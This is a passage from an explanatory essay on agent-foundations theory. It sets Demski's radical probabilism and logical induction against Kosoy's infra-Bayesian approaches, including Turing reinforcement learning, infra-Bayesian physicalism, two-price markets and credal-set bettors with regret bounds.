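Demski does not think Turing reinforcement learning addresses radical probabilism at all. In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he accepts that it may deal with logical uncertainty, a major reason for interest in radical probabilism. But the agent still revises its beliefs by the infra-Bayesian rule, and he sees no reason why a rational agent must always do so. He expects that infra-Bayesians would need some unrealistic assumptions to justify their rule over the alternatives, though he is not sure which.

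He then asked whether the proposal is at least complete, meaning that a Turing reinforcement learner could represent any agent X that combined the two theories. The learner would run X as a program and hold a partial model whose only content is "trust what X outputs". Kosoy replied that she was pretty sure this was possible, though she gave no proof there.

Demski worried about how much computation this answer would require, since another agent may need far more computation to model X's thinking than X needs to think. Kosoy agrees that an agent with only opaque hypotheses would need too much data and computing power. She suggests a compromise in which hypotheses have some visible structure and use opaque programs as components. For instance, the city's traffic hypothesis could explicitly specify how trips on the three roads are related and call a separate program to forecast the weather.

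Even if Kosoy is right about this kind of completeness, it does not bring us much closer to a joint theory. Someone has to design X before another agent can trust it, and designing X was the original problem.

Demski also wants a theory that leaves the source of the updates unspecified. Someone may sleep on a decision and wake up with a firmer view, without being able to name anything they learned overnight. Demski thinks we should be able to call this change rational without assuming that it came from evidence, though he allows that it may have. The logical induction criterion permits this, but in Turing reinforcement learning every change has to come from an observation or from the output of a program the agent chose to run.

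Another difficulty is that the infra-Bayesian update itself takes computation. A realistic version of the scientist's six-cell table would have far too many cells for her to fill in, and she would be uncertain about her own beliefs until she did. Demski observes that the theory shows how to get a regret bound for an agent that can perform the full update, and asks what happens to the bound when the agent can only search for good hypotheses and approximate the result.

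Kosoy replied that she hoped some class of hypotheses is small enough to handle and rich enough to be useful. She thinks the simplest explanation for deep learning's success is that such a class exists, but said she could only speculate about what it looks like. The efficient algorithm that she and Pathak published in 2026 covers one narrow class, which contains no programs.

### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

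Kosoy and Appel developed the idea further in infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in late 2021, to remove the boundary between an agent and its environment. A hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, and the agent has to find itself inside that description. Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that Turing reinforcement learning was the starting point.

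Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and the outputs of all programs. Suppose a machine runs a program P, prints P's output with probability 0.7, and prints "error" otherwise. To ask what would happen if P output 0, the agent keeps only the members of its set that give probability zero to P outputting 1. The machine then prints 0 or "error". If the agent instead assumes that P outputs 1, the machine prints 1 or "error".

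In infra-Bayesian logic, the agent uses "and" to combine its hypothesis with the statement "P outputs 0". Logicians usually find it hard to say what would follow if a computation had a different result, because logic determines the actual result. But an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the result can simply take the part of its belief in which the result is 0.

Kosoy and Appel use these counterfactuals to define what it means for the universe to run a program. The universe runs P if the physical world would look different depending on P's output. If the two predictions didn't overlap, the agent could be sure that the universe was running P. Here they overlap on "error", so the hypothesis implies only that the universe runs P with some probability. The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code. It expects to see a red room if the universe would look different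 depending on how its program responded to one.

The theory therefore represents uncertainty about computations and about the world in a single set, but it does not make changes of belief fluid. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of logical uncertainty as such. She also said that the formalism is updateless, meaning that the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. Its later actions can depend on the results of computations, but only in ways that the original policy laid down, which is close to the opposite of what Demski has in mind.

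It also does not remove the difficulty with uncomputable values. Kosoy's model gives every program an output, including programs that never halt. She regards this as harmless because the agent will never see evidence about the imaginary outputs and will stay uncertain about them. That is reasonable for an agent that cares only about what it can observe, but an agent might also care whether a certain program ever halts. For each number n, a second program can check whether the first has halted within n steps, so "it halts" means that at least one of these infinitely many checks succeeds. A closed set cannot express certainty that one of them succeeds together with complete ignorance of which, and the same problem arose with the colleague who promised to press a button. Demski said in 2021 that he had not thought much about how Turing reinforcement learning would handle the procrastination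 paradox.

### A market with two prices

Demski's own suggestion is a market that keeps a gap between its buying and selling prices. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed has a single price for each sentence, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent buys at the lower expectation and sells at the upper expectation, which is the largest expected value over the set. For a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true,

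selling price of φ = 1 − buying price of "not φ"

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the scientist's theory is true, and both parties cancel the trade if the light does not bend. With complete Knightian uncertainty about the program's output, the scientist will pay up to 20 cents for the ticket and sell it for 60 cents or more. She will pay up to 40 cents for the opposite ticket. Once the program outputs 1, both prices of the original ticket become 60 cents, so calculation alone has closed the gap. Turing reinforcement learning leaves out how traders in a market might narrow or move the gap without anyone naming the calculation responsible.

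A gap between buying and selling prices might also help the agent that waits forever for a program to halt. That agent keeps waiting because it prices "the program halts" at 60 cents and values pressing the button now at only 0.5. If the selling price were 60 cents but the buying price only 20, a worst-case rule would value waiting at about 0.2, and the agent would press the button at once, even if the program was going to halt the next day.

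No one seems to have published a version of logical induction with two prices. Demski said he was not sure what formalism could unify the theories, though he strongly suspected that one exists. The missing pieces are a criterion, an algorithm and a theorem about reward.

The existing criterion does not work as it stands, because an agent can satisfy it too easily by setting a wide gap between its buying and selling prices. If the agent buys every ticket at $0 and sells it at $1, no trader can ever make money from it, even though the agent has learned nothing. A logical inductor's market would also still meet the criterion if its buying prices were 10 cents lower and its selling prices 10 cents higher, with both kept between $0 and $1, because every trade would be at least as bad for the trader as before. A useful criterion would have to penalise a gap that is wider than it needs to be. Regret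 could supply the penalty, since an agent that refuses good bets earns less than a true model guarantees, but only for bets that the agent has a chance to take.

The conditions linking one day's prices to the next also become weaker. With a single price, today's price must equal the average of the prices the agent expects tomorrow. With two prices, a trader who buys a ticket from the agent today and sells it back tomorrow is sure of a profit only if the agent's buying price tomorrow is certain to exceed its selling price today. An agent that buys at 20 cents and sells at 60 today could know that it will buy at 55 and sell at 90 tomorrow, and this trade would not exploit it.

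The algorithm has a similar problem. It looks for prices at which the combined trader stops trading, but this condition no longer picks out one answer when the market can buy and sell at different prices. If the trader values a ticket at 60 cents, the only single price at which it stops trading is 60 cents. But it also won't trade if the market buys at 50 and sells at 70, or buys at 10 and sells at 95.

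Even a good pair of prices for every sentence would not be enough, because credal sets contain more information. Demski notes that interval probability is close to infra-Bayesianism "but not all the way". Suppose a ball is drawn at random from an urn of 60 red, black and yellow balls, with 10 of one colour, 20 of another and 30 of the third. One hypothesis allows these numbers to be assigned to the colours in any order. Under a narrower hypothesis, the numbers of red, black and yellow balls are 10, 20 and 30, or 20, 30 and 10, or 30, 10 and 20. Under both hypotheses, each colour has a chance between 1/6 and 1/2, and each pair of colours has a chance between 1/2 and 5/6. The two credal sets therefore give the same interval for every sentence about the colour of the ball, even though they are different sets.

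Under the wider hypothesis, a ticket that pays $1 for black and 50 cents for red is worth 33 cents in the worst case, which is 10 black and 20 red balls. The narrower hypothesis excludes that case, and its worst case makes the ticket worth 42 cents. A logical inductor calculates the expected value of a LUV from the prices of sentences. If it applied the same formula to buying prices, it would get 33 cents under either hypothesis. A market with gaps would therefore have to quote prices for LUVs directly.

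### Bettors that hold credal sets

The regret bounds that Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025 already use a market to estimate what each action would lead to. They cite Garrabrant and colleagues as an inspiration for this method, along with Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* and earlier work by Shafer, Vovk and Takemura on defensive forecasting. Their theorems, however, are not about proofs or mathematical sentences.

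Every model in the agent's class has its own bettor, which owns a share of the market's wealth. The market's odds are a single probability distribution over outcomes for each action. A bettor whose credal set contains those odds makes no bet. Otherwise, the bettor finds the member μ of its set that is closest to the market's odds m, and after outcome o its wealth becomes

old wealth · (√(μ(o)/m(o)) + D²)

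Here D is the Hellinger distance between μ and m, which measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart.

Suppose the market gives heads a probability of 0.5 and a bettor's model puts the chance between 0.6 and 0.8. The nearest probability in that range is 0.6, so D² is about 0.005. The bettor gains about 10% of its wealth if the coin lands heads and loses about 10% if it lands tails. On average, it breaks even if the market is right and gains at least 2% a round if its model is true.

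The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens, which limits how much any bettor can gain. With a million models, each bettor starts with about one two-millionth of the total, so it can grow its wealth by a factor of at most about two million. If a bettor's model is true, the odds cannot stay far outside that model's set for long. This is why the bound on the estimation error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

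One more bettor protects the agent from estimates that are too optimistic. This pessimistic bettor starts with almost half of the wealth and gains whenever the actual reward is lower than the market's estimate. When the arm pays 0.8 but the estimate stays at 0.9, the pessimistic bettor takes money from the others until the estimate falls.

The argument has the same form as the one behind logical induction, but the imprecision is in the sets the bettors hold, not in a gap between the market's prices, as Demski expected. Appel and Kosoy also prove that allowing the estimates themselves to be sets does not change the worst-case value of dec(ε), the coefficient in their regret bound. A single price therefore appears to be enough to limit regret, provided that the bettors can have partial opinions. This is evidence that a joint theory does not need a price gap, although it leaves open whether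 a gap would help with questions that never affect the agent's reward.

In 2019 Kosoy said that logical induction had influenced her move towards incomplete models, but she doubted that its forecasting method was important, because maximin seemed more natural for an agent that acts. The 2025 algorithm, however, uses a market to make its predictions and maximin to set the standard for its rewards. Its wealth rule differs from the infra-Bayesian update because it ignores payoffs in excluded branches. This difference partly answers Demski's complaint about insisting on one update rule.

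The construction still falls short of what he wants. The bettors are a fixed list of models, whereas a logical inductor trades against every efficiently computable strategy. The bettors' wealth changes only when an outcome arrives, so the agent cannot change the odds just by thinking longer. The estimator is computable when there are finitely many models and observations, but Appel and Kosoy do not try to make it efficient.

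The framework may be able to accommodate some of what is missing, because it lets an action be anything that leads to an observation. Running a program could therefore be an action, and the program's output could settle bets. For a finite class of models, the existing regret bound should then apply to an agent that learns from computations as well as from the world. Such an agent would have sets of distributions, a market and a guarantee about reward. Its beliefs about the world would also seem to change fluidly to anyone who could not see its computer. But the market would have to finish its calculations before each action, and the theory would not describe what the agent should believe while those calculations were running.
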